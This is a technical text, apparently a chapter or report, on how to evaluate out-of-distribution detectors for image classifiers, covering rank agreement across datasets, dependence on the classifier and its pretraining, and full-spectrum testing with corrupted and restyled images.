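| ReAct | 9 | 2 | 49 |
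| Mahalanobis | 10 | 17 | 49 |
| The other 13 together | | | 103 |

The squared rank differences add up to 824, so ρ = 1 − 4,944/6,840 = 0.28. Two random rankings of 19 items would have a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The best detector on CIFAR-10 ranks 15th on ImageNet-1K, and the best on ImageNet-1K ranks 16th on CIFAR-10.

Three detectors (ASH, KNN and ViM) contribute two thirds of the total. Removing them and re-ranking the other 16 would give a correlation of 0.69. But these three are among the detectors most often proposed as improvements on MSP, so leaving them out would hide the problem.

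The classifier changes along with the dataset, from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the dataset. Other pairs of datasets help to separate the two effects. The next table repeats the calculation for every pair, first with all 19 detectors and then without the four that have a near-OOD AUROC below 62% on ImageNet-1K. Those four do badly on most datasets, so including them can make the rankings look more alike than they are among usable detectors.

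| Near-OOD results compared | Classifiers | ρ, 19 detectors | ρ, 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | both ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 | both ResNet-18 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 | both ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
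| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Results on CIFAR-10 differ the most from those on the other datasets. They agree only moderately with results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which also use a ResNet-18, so the change of network cannot explain all of the disagreement. Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 agree closely, although CIFAR-100 has small images and ImageNet-200 has large ones. The number of classes may be one reason, since CIFAR-10 has ten and the others have at least 100, but four datasets are too few to establish that. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share their OOD test sets, which probably raises the agreement between them.

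A gain on CIFAR-10 alone is therefore very weak evidence of a gain on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 gives better evidence, and training on it takes much less compute. These correlations apply only to ResNets. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct lose much of their performance on vision transformers.

### Whether near-OOD and far-OOD gains rise together

Zhang and colleagues plotted near-OOD against far-OOD AUROC for ImageNet-1K and concluded that the two are roughly proportional, so improving one is likely to help the other. Their results for ViM and KNN contradict this as a general rule. Compared with MSP, ViM gains 7.5 points on far-OOD but loses 3.9 on near-OOD, and KNN gains 5.0 but loses 4.9. CIDER, which trains the network to form tight, well-separated classes, gains 7.0 and loses 7.1.

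Among the 19 post-hoc detectors, the rank correlation between near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K is 0.42. Most of that comes from the four weakest detectors, which take the last four places on both measures. Among the other 15, the correlation is −0.18. Far-OOD results therefore help to identify detectors that hardly work, but not to choose among the rest. ASH and ReAct are exceptions that can make far-OOD results look more predictive than they are, because they rank first and second on both measures.

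Gains are also easier to obtain on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, the largest post-hoc gain over MSP is 10.5 points for far-OOD data and 2.2 points for near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because near-OOD data is harder and partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. A detector's average over all OOD sets can therefore rise while it gets worse on near-OOD data.

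### Win counts, average ranks and significance tests

Researchers usually want one summary of results on many datasets, and the choice of summary can change which detector ranks first. The simplest summary is the average AUROC. Among the eight detectors in the table of gains, ReAct has the highest average gain over MSP, at 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for temperature scaling. But two thirds of ReAct's total gain comes from far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K. Without that column, both detectors gain about 0.6 points on average.

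A win count avoids this by ignoring the size of each difference. By that measure, temperature scaling beats MSP in all eight columns and ReAct in only five. But a win count gives a narrow win as much weight as a large one. In the 2021 comparison with all the training data, five of the Mahalanobis distance's 12 wins over ODIN came with networks trained on house numbers, each by less than one point. With a tenth of the data, ODIN won 13 of the 16 pairs, yet its average AUROC was 77.8%, against 77.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. Two large wins for the Mahalanobis distance, both with house numbers as OOD data, made up for nearly all of its losses.

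Average ranks take all the detectors into account at once. Each detector gets a rank in every column, and the ranks are then averaged. For five of the detectors in Zhang and colleagues' results, the eight columns give these averages, where lower is better:

| Detector | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 2.63 |
| KNN | 2.75 |
| ASH | 2.88 |
| ReAct | 3.00 |
| MSP | 3.75 |

The order of two detectors by average rank can depend on which other detectors are compared. Adding ViM pushes temperature scaling down one place in five columns and KNN down one place in only three. KNN then has an average rank of 3.13 and temperature scaling has 3.25, so KNN moves ahead although neither detector's results have changed. A paper that reports average ranks should therefore include every serious competitor.

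Significance tests measure how easily differences this large could arise by chance. For two methods, the sign test treats each dataset pair as a fair coin toss. If ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance were equally likely to win each pair, one of them would win at least 12 of 16 about 7.7% of the time, and at least 13 about 2.1% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, only ODIN's lead with a tenth of the data would be significant.

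The Friedman test does the same for average ranks. With k detectors, N datasets and average ranks R₁, …, R_k, its statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

For the five detectors above, it is 2.5. If the order of the detectors in each column were random, a value at least that large would occur about 64% of the time, so these results do not establish any overall order. The detectors are not necessarily equally good, because ASH is far better than MSP in some columns and far worse in others, and those differences cancel out in the average.

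Both tests assume that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful here. The 16 pairs involve only three ID datasets, and pairs with the same ID dataset also share networks and ID test images. If each ID dataset counted as a single comparison, one of two equally good methods would win on all three a quarter of the time by chance. A new ID dataset with a newly trained classifier therefore adds more evidence than another OOD set for the same classifier. Significance tests also don't show whether a gain is large enough to matter to a user.

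### Recent comparisons and leaderboards

Denipitiyage and colleagues (CVPR 2026) tested RankOOD with the OpenOOD setup and averaged the results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. RankOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 85.39%, second to outlier exposure at 89.32% and ahead of MSP at 83.88%. On far-OOD data, it came third with 89.65%.

The gains are more uneven than the averages show. CIFAR-10 alone accounted for 70% of RankOOD's average reduction in near-OOD FPR@95 relative to MSP. LogitNorm's near-OOD average in this comparison, 84.49%, is also higher than MSP's, but LogitNorm beats MSP only on CIFAR-10. G-ODIN, another training-time method, has the highest far-OOD average, 91.17%, but its near-OOD average is 2.7 points below MSP's.

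The comparison leaves out ImageNet-1K. RankOOD's results on ImageNet-200 are the most useful for predicting how it might do there, but the good agreement between the two datasets applies to post-hoc detectors, and RankOOD retrains the network. The main results list only the baselines that reached the top five in at least one setting. The supplement by Denipitiyage and colleagues has results for all 35 baselines and for each OOD set. Readers need the results for each set to see whether a gain comes from just one of them.

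OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps six separate leaderboards instead of one overall ranking. Each of the four ID datasets has one, and ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K each have a second, full-spectrum version. This is sensible because results on CIFAR-10 predict results on ImageNet-1K poorly.

The top score on any leaderboard is partly luck. If 40 methods were equally good and each result had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score would be about 0.65 points above their common level on average. The top method would usually score lower in a new training run, so a narrow lead needs confirmation with newly trained networks.

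Comparisons that use common rules can still disagree. Tajwar and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and found that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 75.3%, 2.8 points below MSP. In OpenOOD v1.5, it averaged 58.7% over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, 21.6 points below MSP. Tiny ImageNet alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the Mahalanobis distance had also reached 75.3% on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet would have to be 42%, which is worse than chance. The other obvious difference is the classifier. Tajwar and colleagues used a ResNet-34 trained for 200 epochs, while OpenOOD v1.5 used a ResNet-18 trained for 100.

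## Repeating the test on other classifiers and pretrained models

Tajwar et al. and Zhang et al. got very different results for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100, probably because they used different classifiers. A post-hoc detector computes its scores from the features and logits of a network trained for another purpose, so changing the network changes its scores. A gain over MSP on one ResNet-50 may therefore disappear with another architecture, or even with the same architecture trained differently.

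### How the classifier changes the score

ASH shows how much the activation function can matter. A ResNet's features come from a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. ASH-S, one version of the detector, keeps only the largest features and multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of all features and s₂ the sum of those it keeps. If it keeps one feature out of four, the features 6, 3, 2 and 1 give a ratio of 12/6 and a factor of 7.4. Vision transformers usually have no ReLU at this point, so their features can be negative. The features 6, −3, −4 and 1 give a ratio of 0/6 and a factor of 1. The detector keeps the 6 in both cases, but in the second the factor depends on how much the positive and negative values cancel.

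The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to the length of the feature vector. It assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and a shared covariance matrix C. If this assumption held, the squared length of a vector from class c would stay close to ‖μ_c‖² + tr(C), where tr(C) is the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that lengths vary much more than this in many networks, both within and between classes. Short vectors then tend to be scored as in-distribution whatever their direction.

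Suppose a class has the mean (3, 0) and C is the identity matrix. An ID input with features (8, 0) points in the same direction as the mean and scores 25. An OOD input with features (0, 2) points in an unrelated direction but scores 13, so it looks more familiar than the ID input. Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. With all three vectors scaled to length 1, and C left unchanged for simplicity, the ID input scores 0 and the OOD input scores 2.

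Variation in feature length helps explain why a more accurate classifier can be worse for detection. With the Mahalanobis distance and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, accepted 58.2% of NINCO images. A ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%, and its feature lengths were close to what the formula assumes. Normalisation reduced SwinV2-B's rate to 31.3% but raised the ViT's to 35.7%, so it can make detection somewhat worse when feature lengths already fit that assumption.

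Blank images produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. On a SwinV2 network, the plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 synthetic tests from the NINCO paper, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

### ResNets and transformers

Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K: a ResNet-50 (76.18% accuracy) and two transformers, a ViT-B/16 (81.14%) and a Swin-T (81.59%). ReAct and ASH, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did clearly worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Overall, the transformers had no clear advantage in detection despite their higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks.

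The networks in their comparison differ in both architecture and training, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the 44 public ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested share an architecture. The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, averaged over the five OpenOOD test sets (lower is better). "21K" marks networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

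| Classifier | MSP | ReAct | ASH-S | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | 72.0 | 99.4 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 86.9 | 99.5 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| SwinV2-B, 21K | 43.4 | 30.9 | 77.0 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/16, 21K | 46.5 | 36.0 | 94.9 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
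| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 90.7 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

The two ResNet-50s give opposite results. One was trained contrastively, which pulls features of the same class together. On that network, ASH-S beats MSP by 13 points, and the Mahalanobis distance does no better than random scores, which would accept about 95% of out-of-distribution inputs. On the other, ASH-S is worse than MSP and the Mahalanobis distance is 22.5 points better. Both networks use ReLU, so negative features can't explain the difference. Across the 44 classifiers, ASH-S did worse than random scores on 25.

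Mahalanobis++ has a lower average than MSP on all 44, which is unusually consistent. Müller and Hein proposed the method, but its relative version also beats MSP in Rozumnyi and colleagues' results on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The size of the gain is less certain, because the gain with EVA02-L on that set is 5.5 points, far below the table's average of 17.8 points for Mahalanobis++.

### The same network trained in different ways

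*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by using only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. It splits the variation in AUROC into parts, including the interaction between classifier and detector, which is what remains after subtracting the average effect of each. For ASH-S and the Mahalanobis distance on the two ResNet-50s in the table, the average acceptance rate is 66.5%. The choice of detector shifts it by 6.0 points either way and the choice of classifier by 1.6, but the interaction shifts each result by 21.4.

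That is an extreme case. Across 56 networks, 21 detectors and four categories of OOD data, the interaction between classifier and detector accounted for 21% of the variation, more than either alone. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%. Without near-OOD data, on which all the detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

OOD detection tended to be better with more accurate networks, but only up to the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. Training with MixUp or CutMix, which combine pairs of images, raises accuracy but narrows the range of maximum logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more. The performance of ReAct and SCALE, a relative of ASH, declined markedly because both methods rely on activation patterns typical of standard training.

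SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from several layers, came second at 6.5 and varied less between networks. GRAM's second place needs confirmation, because in Zhang and colleagues' results for the standard ResNet-50 it trails MSP by 14.3 points on near-OOD data and 5.5 on far-OOD data. The ranking in *One Model, Many Behaviors* also includes digits, clothing and synthetic images, which may explain the disagreement, but the two tests may also have configured GRAM differently.

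Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its training images, can increase or reduce a gain. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD AUROC for five training recipes. The last two columns give ASH's gain over MSP in points.

| Training | MSP, ImageNet-1K | ASH, ImageNet-1K | Gain, ImageNet-1K | Gain, ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.02 | 78.17 | +2.15 | −0.96 |
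| AugMix | 77.49 | 82.16 | +4.67 | −0.62 |
| RandAugment | 76.60 | 79.81 | +3.21 | −1.61 |
| PixMix | 76.86 | 78.92 | +2.06 | −0.79 |
| RegMixup | 77.04 | 78.45 | +1.41 | −4.75 |

On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised ASH by 4.0 points and MSP by only 1.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images push a network towards features that carry the meaning of a class, so OOD images activate it less. They describe the benefits of augmentation and better detectors as complementary. But on ImageNet-200, ASH trails MSP with every training recipe, and RegMixup improved MSP by 0.8 points while lowering ASH by 3.0.

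Fine-tuning settings can matter just as much. In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 vision transformers. Using the Mahalanobis distance, most ViT-B/16s pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01 accepted almost none of the synthetic images. Those fine-tuned at 0.03 all accepted at least 30%, although some were among the most accurate networks in the study.

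### CLIP and DINOv2

CLIP can classify images without training on the user's classes. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it compares an image with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Dividing the similarities by a small temperature gives logits, so MSP and the maximum logit apply as usual.

Suppose a photograph of a car has similarities of 0.19 to "dog", 0.13 to "cat" and 0.12 to "horse". At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 99.7%, so MSP wrongly accepts the photograph as ID. NegLabel, which adds names from outside the ID classes, can correct this if its list includes a suitable name. If one of the added names is "car", with a similarity of 0.27, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.03%.

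In the 2024 version of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues used MSP and the maximum logit to compare three classifiers with the same ViT-Base architecture: an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier, zero-shot CLIP, and DINOv2 with a single trained layer on top. DINOv2 learns from images without labels. CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 was better on both. That fits Li and colleagues' argument that training on class labels alone neglects features that don't separate those classes.

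Zhang and colleagues thought it was too early to draw conclusions about CLIP, because most detectors did not work with it in zero-shot form. More detectors work with fine-tuned CLIP models. In Müller and Hein's 2024 tests, feature-based detectors on such models commonly accepted more than 90% of OOD images, and the maximum logit worked best. In the 2025 tests, on other CLIP models, one feature-based detector did better. With a ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ accepted 35.8% of NINCO images, compared with 49.7% for MSP and 57.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. A plausible reason is that CLIP is trained with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so training does little to control that length.

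Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) caution in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that the usual OOD sets for ImageNet may be too easy because their content differs so much from ImageNet's. Researchers have responded by splitting ImageNet into ID and OOD classes, as in ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for NegLabel support this concern, since the method's WordNet list worked very well on iNaturalist plants but badly on Fi-ImageNet-1k. A vision-language detector's gain on iNaturalist is therefore weak evidence of a gain on harder classes.

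Some of these detectors are few-shot, meaning they also use a few ID images. A fair baseline for them is MSP on a CLIP model adapted with the same images, since zero-shot MSP uses less information.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

CLIP learnt from a vast collection of captioned images that almost certainly included cars, but a car can still be OOD for a user whose classes are cats, dogs and horses. Miyai and colleagues define an image as OOD for CLIP if it belongs to none of the classes the user names, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. This definition settles how to score a test, but not whether results on cars predict results on things that rarely appear online.

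The same problem affects networks pretrained with labels. SSB-hard, like ImageNet-OOD, takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that dataset has probably learnt to recognise many of those classes. For this reason, *One Model, Many Behaviors* used only networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

Detection can still be hard despite this exposure. With a ConvNeXtV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis++ accepted 46.9% of SSB-hard images as in-distribution, compared with 60.1% for MSP. Known objects in the images account for some of those acceptances, but probably not all.

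Comparing an architecture with and without pretraining shows whether a gain depends on pretraining. These are the percentages of NINCO images accepted in Müller and Hein's 2025 tests.

| Architecture | MSP, 1K only | Mahalanobis++, 1K only | MSP, with 21K | Mahalanobis++, with 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 62.9 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 22.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 69.5 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 31.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 66.7 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 38.8 |

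Across ten pairs of models with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, Mahalanobis++ beats MSP by an average of 14.2 points without it and 20.2 points with it. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require this pretraining. The extra six points could come from exposure to the test classes or from better features in general.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), an early study of pretrained networks on near-OOD data, controlled for accuracy when comparing pretraining with and without labels. A vision transformer pretrained without labels was less accurate after fine-tuning than one pretrained with labels, so the study added a version of the label-pretrained model that was fine-tuned for fewer steps, which brought the two to similar accuracy. Any remaining difference in detection was then harder to attribute to accuracy.

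To estimate the effect of exposure, a tester can divide the OOD classes into those that appear in the pretraining data and those that don't. The tester can check the list of labels for ImageNet-21K, or search the captions for web data if they are public, although captions don't always mention every object in a picture. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the tester needs a network trained only on ID data as a control. Suppose the pretrained network has an AUROC of 92% on exposed classes and 84% on the others, while the control has 80% and 78%. The exposed classes are two points easier even for the control, so exposure would account for about six points of the eight-point gap.

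If nobody can inspect the pretraining data, the best substitute is to test on new photographs of subjects that are rare online or did not exist when the model was trained. This matters less for a shop's product classifier, which will mostly encounter objects that are common on the web. The benefit of having seen such objects in pretraining should carry over there, but a wildlife survey looking for little-known species can't rely on it.

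### A minimum set of classifiers

For a claimed gain on ImageNet-1K, the following classifiers cover the changes that have reversed earlier results:

- **A standard ResNet-50** with about 76% accuracy, so that the results are comparable with published ones.
- **Two more ResNet-50s**, one trained with MixUp or CutMix and one trained contrastively. They test whether the gain depends on the training recipe.
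- **A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K**, which tests the detector on features that can be negative.
- **The same transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K**, which shows how much of the gain depends on pretraining.
- **DINOv2 with one trained layer**, and zero-shot CLIP if the detector can work with text labels.
- **The classifier that the user plans to deploy**, with its exact weights, since even the learning rate can change the result.

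The tester should compare the detector with MSP on each classifier, report each result separately, and state whether the detector's settings were fixed in advance or tuned for each classifier. In Müller and Hein's tests, ReAct beats MSP by 1.7 points on average, but it is 12.5 points better with SwinV2-B and 27.4 points worse with the more accurate ResNet-50.

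## Testing with corrupted and restyled images that should be accepted

A test whose ID images are all ordinary photographs can't show whether a detector accepts a blurred dog, even with a different classifier. Full-spectrum testing adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the training classes, all of which a detector meant to find new classes should accept. On ImageNet-1K, adding these images lowers near-OOD AUROC by more than ten points for most detectors, and some detectors that scored below MSP then score above it.

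### One change to the standard test

Zhang and colleagues keep the OOD sets from the standard test and change only the ID images. The tester scores the clean ID images and each OOD set as usual. The tester then scores the shifted images with the same classifier and detector, merges them with the clean ones, and recomputes AUROC against each OOD set. Any drop must come from shifted images that score as more suspicious than clean ones. For ImageNet-1K, the merged ID data looks like this:

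| ID images | Number | Share of ID data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean validation images | 45,000 | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 10,000 | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-R (other styles) | 30,000 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 10,000 | 10.5% |

The corrupted images are a random sample spread evenly over ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types and five severities. ImageNet-V2 contains photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. It comes in versions of 10,000 images each, and the table is based on the assumption that the benchmark uses one of them.

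Corrupted images make up only about a tenth of the ID data. If a detector's AUROC on ImageNet-C rose by ten points, its full-spectrum AUROC would rise by about one point. The same rise on ImageNet-R would add more than three points, although ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes. A full-spectrum result therefore depends more on paintings and cartoons than on fog or noise. The imbalance is greater in the ImageNet-200 version, which keeps all of ImageNet-R but only 200 classes of the other sets.

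### AUROC on the shifted images alone

Three methods from the benchmark are useful to compare with MSP. GradNorm computes the gradient of a loss that compares the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution, and treats a small gradient as a sign that the image is OOD. SHE compares an image's features with the average features of training images from the predicted class. MOS is a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups and uses the groups for both classification and detection.

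Zhang and colleagues report AUROC for the clean images and for the merged data. The pooling rule for AUROC, which weights each part by its number of images, gives the missing figure for the shifted images:

AUROC(full) = (45/95) × AUROC(clean) + (50/95) × AUROC(shifted)

Solving for the last term gives

AUROC(shifted) = 1.9 × AUROC(full) − 0.9 × AUROC(clean)

For MSP, this is 1.9 × 60.79 − 0.9 × 76.02 = 47.1. The published figures are averages over two near-OOD sets, but the rule still applies because both sets are compared with the same ID images.

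| Method | Clean ID images | Full spectrum | Shifted ID images alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47.1 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 49.9 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53.5 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60.2 |

MSP comes first on clean images and last in the full-spectrum test. On shifted images alone, its AUROC is slightly below chance, so it does not separate new-class images from cartoons or corrupted photographs of training classes. GradNorm and SHE overtake MSP, but they are also close to chance on these images. Using all three versions of ImageNet-V2 in the benchmark would raise MSP's AUROC from 47 to about 51, which is still close to chance.

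The new ranking depends on the share of shifted images, which is 53% of the ID data in the benchmark. If the AUROCs in the table stayed the same, MOS would overtake MSP at a share of about 20%, GradNorm at 32% and SHE at 44%. In a wildlife survey where one photograph in ten is blurred or badly lit, MSP would therefore still have a higher overall AUROC than the other three. SHE's lead of 0.42 points is also too small to mean much, since it comes from a single pretrained ResNet-50.

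GradNorm and SHE do better on far-OOD data. GradNorm's lead over MSP grows from 5.0 points on clean images to 11.2 in the full-spectrum test, and SHE's grows from 5.7 to 10.7. By the same calculation, AUROC on shifted images is 77.4% for GradNorm and 75.9% for SHE, compared with 60.7% for MSP. Both detectors can therefore separate restyled or corrupted ID images from textures and plants fairly well, though they can hardly separate them from new classes that resemble the training classes.

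### Why MSP did best in another study

Yang and colleagues found that MSP was less affected by covariate shift than every newer detector they tested. They replaced the clean ID images with shifted ones instead of merging the two, so their figures directly measure the quantity derived above. The OOD images come from ImageNet-OOD, and the table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

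| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| Maximum logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| ASH-B | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| KNN | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

The maximum logit leads MSP by 0.7 points on clean images but trails it by 7.6 on ImageNet-R. ViM ties with MSP on clean images but trails it by 12.1 points on ImageNet-R. MSP's lead is much smaller over ASH-B on ImageNet-R (1.8 points) and over maximum cosine on ImageNet-C (0.1 points).

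The size of the logits may partly explain this. The maximum logit and the energy score depend on the logits' overall level, but MSP depends only on the gaps between them. If blur lowers all the logits of a photograph of a dog by the same amount, its MSP score stays the same, but the other two detectors rate the image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. For the same reason, MSP fails to flag an out-of-distribution car if the car's logits are all low but the gaps between them stay large. Real corruptions also narrow the gaps between logits, so MSP gets worse too.

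Shifted images might be less similar to the training data than the new classes are, so Yang and colleagues compared images at similar distances. They measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on other photographs. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC against clean ImageNet-1K images. For energy, the fitted AUROC at distance zero was between 85.0% and 87.4% for ImageNet-R, and between 75.5% and 77.9% for ImageNet-OOD. ViM and ReAct also separated ImageNet-R from clean images significantly better than they separated ImageNet-OOD, while the intervals for MSP overlapped. Distance zero is outside the range of real test images, but the plotted results show the same difference at similar distances.

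In the same study, the classifier still labeled the ostrich photograph correctly after it was zoomed. At a threshold that flags 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP and energy would still accept the zoomed photograph, but ViM and ReAct would flag it.

Corruption can raise or lower an image's OOD score. When Yang and colleagues ran detectors on untrained ResNet-50s, severe blur generally raised the scores and severe noise lowered them. An average over all corruption types could hide such opposite effects.

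The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different detectors. Yang and colleagues did not test SHE or MOS, and they tested GradNorm only without shifted images. GradNorm trailed MSP by 5.4 points on ImageNet-OOD in that test, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on clean images. The studies also used different shifted images, OOD sets and networks. The logit example does not explain why GradNorm and SHE overtook MSP, since their scores also depend on the size of the features. Testing GradNorm and SHE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD with the same 13 networks would show whether they still beat MSP.

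### Measuring the drop with the Generalizability Score

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the Generalizability Score (GS) to measure how much a detector loses:

GS = AUROC(clean and altered ID images) − AUROC(clean ID images)

A negative score means the altered images reduced AUROC. The paper's text gives the sign the opposite meaning, but its formula and results match the definition used here.

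In tests by Khazaie and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the other nine are OOD, and the final AUROC is the average over all ten choices of normal class. The OOD score is an image's distance to the nearest normal training image in the features of a pretrained network. For the corruption test, they altered the normal images with 19 corruption types at five severities each. They also tried dividing each feature vector by its length, as Mahalanobis++ does.

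| Network | Clean | With corruptions | GS | Clean, normalised | With corruptions, normalised | GS, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 82.5 | −7.7 | 95.0 | 84.1 | −10.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5 | 70.5 | −19.0 | 97.8 | 89.4 | −8.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.9 | 84.6 | −10.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 | −3.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.3 | 92.6 | −6.7 | 99.4 | 92.5 | −6.9 |

Normalisation greatly improved the ResNet-152 and the smaller transformer. For the ResNet-50, it raised AUROC with and without corruptions, but GS got worse because the clean AUROC rose more. Choosing by GS alone would therefore favour the worse detector. A detector with random scores would have a GS of zero, which Khazaie and colleagues interpret as perfect generalisation. GS is useful only alongside the two AUROCs it is calculated from.

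GS also depends on the share of altered images. If w is that share of the ID data, the pooling rule gives

GS = w × (AUROC(altered) − AUROC(clean))

Each normal class in the corruption test has 1,000 clean images and 95,000 corrupted ones, so w is about 99% and GS nearly equals the full difference between clean and corrupted images. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, w is 53%, so MSP's drop of 15.2 points corresponds to a difference of 28.9 points between clean and shifted images.

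Some training methods, such as CSI, make the problem worse because they teach a network to treat transformed versions of normal images as OOD. In a test with one normal class, adding copies rotated by 90 degrees cut CSI's AUROC from 89.8% to 52.1%. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour method DN2 fell less, from 83.1% to 66.3%.

Khazaie and colleagues also report AUROCs above 99% for normalised features on corrupted images from 30 ImageNet classes. Those results are less informative because the networks were trained on ImageNet, which includes the normal and OOD classes in the test.

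### Removing style from the score

An earlier attempt to solve the problem appeared in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced this kind of test. Its detector, SEM, estimates how unusual an image is overall and subtracts how unusual its style is. It measures style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, where simple properties such as contrast and texture leave their mark. With x_n for these statistics and x for the features from the top of the network, the OOD score is

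S = −log p(x) − (−log p(x_n))

The formula assumes that style and content are independent. The values below are made up to show how it works for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses.

| Image | Overall: −log p(x) | Style: −log p(x_n) | SEM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Blurred dog | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Sharp sheep | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Brick wall | 70 | 50 | 20 |

Without the subtraction, the blurred dog looks more suspicious than the sheep. Subtracting gives the blurred dog the same score as the sharp one, but it also makes the brick wall look like a dog, because most of what made the wall suspicious was its unusual style.

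The paper's tests on handwritten digits show both effects. The shifted ID images were house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection, and one OOD set contained pictures of letters. On clean digits, the energy score had an AUROC of 99.7% against the letters, compared with 88.8% for MSP. Including the shifted digits reduced energy to 25.5% and MSP to 32.5%, so energy went from 11 points above MSP to 7 points below it. SEM fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%. But with clean digits and textures as the OOD images, SEM reached only 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for MSP.

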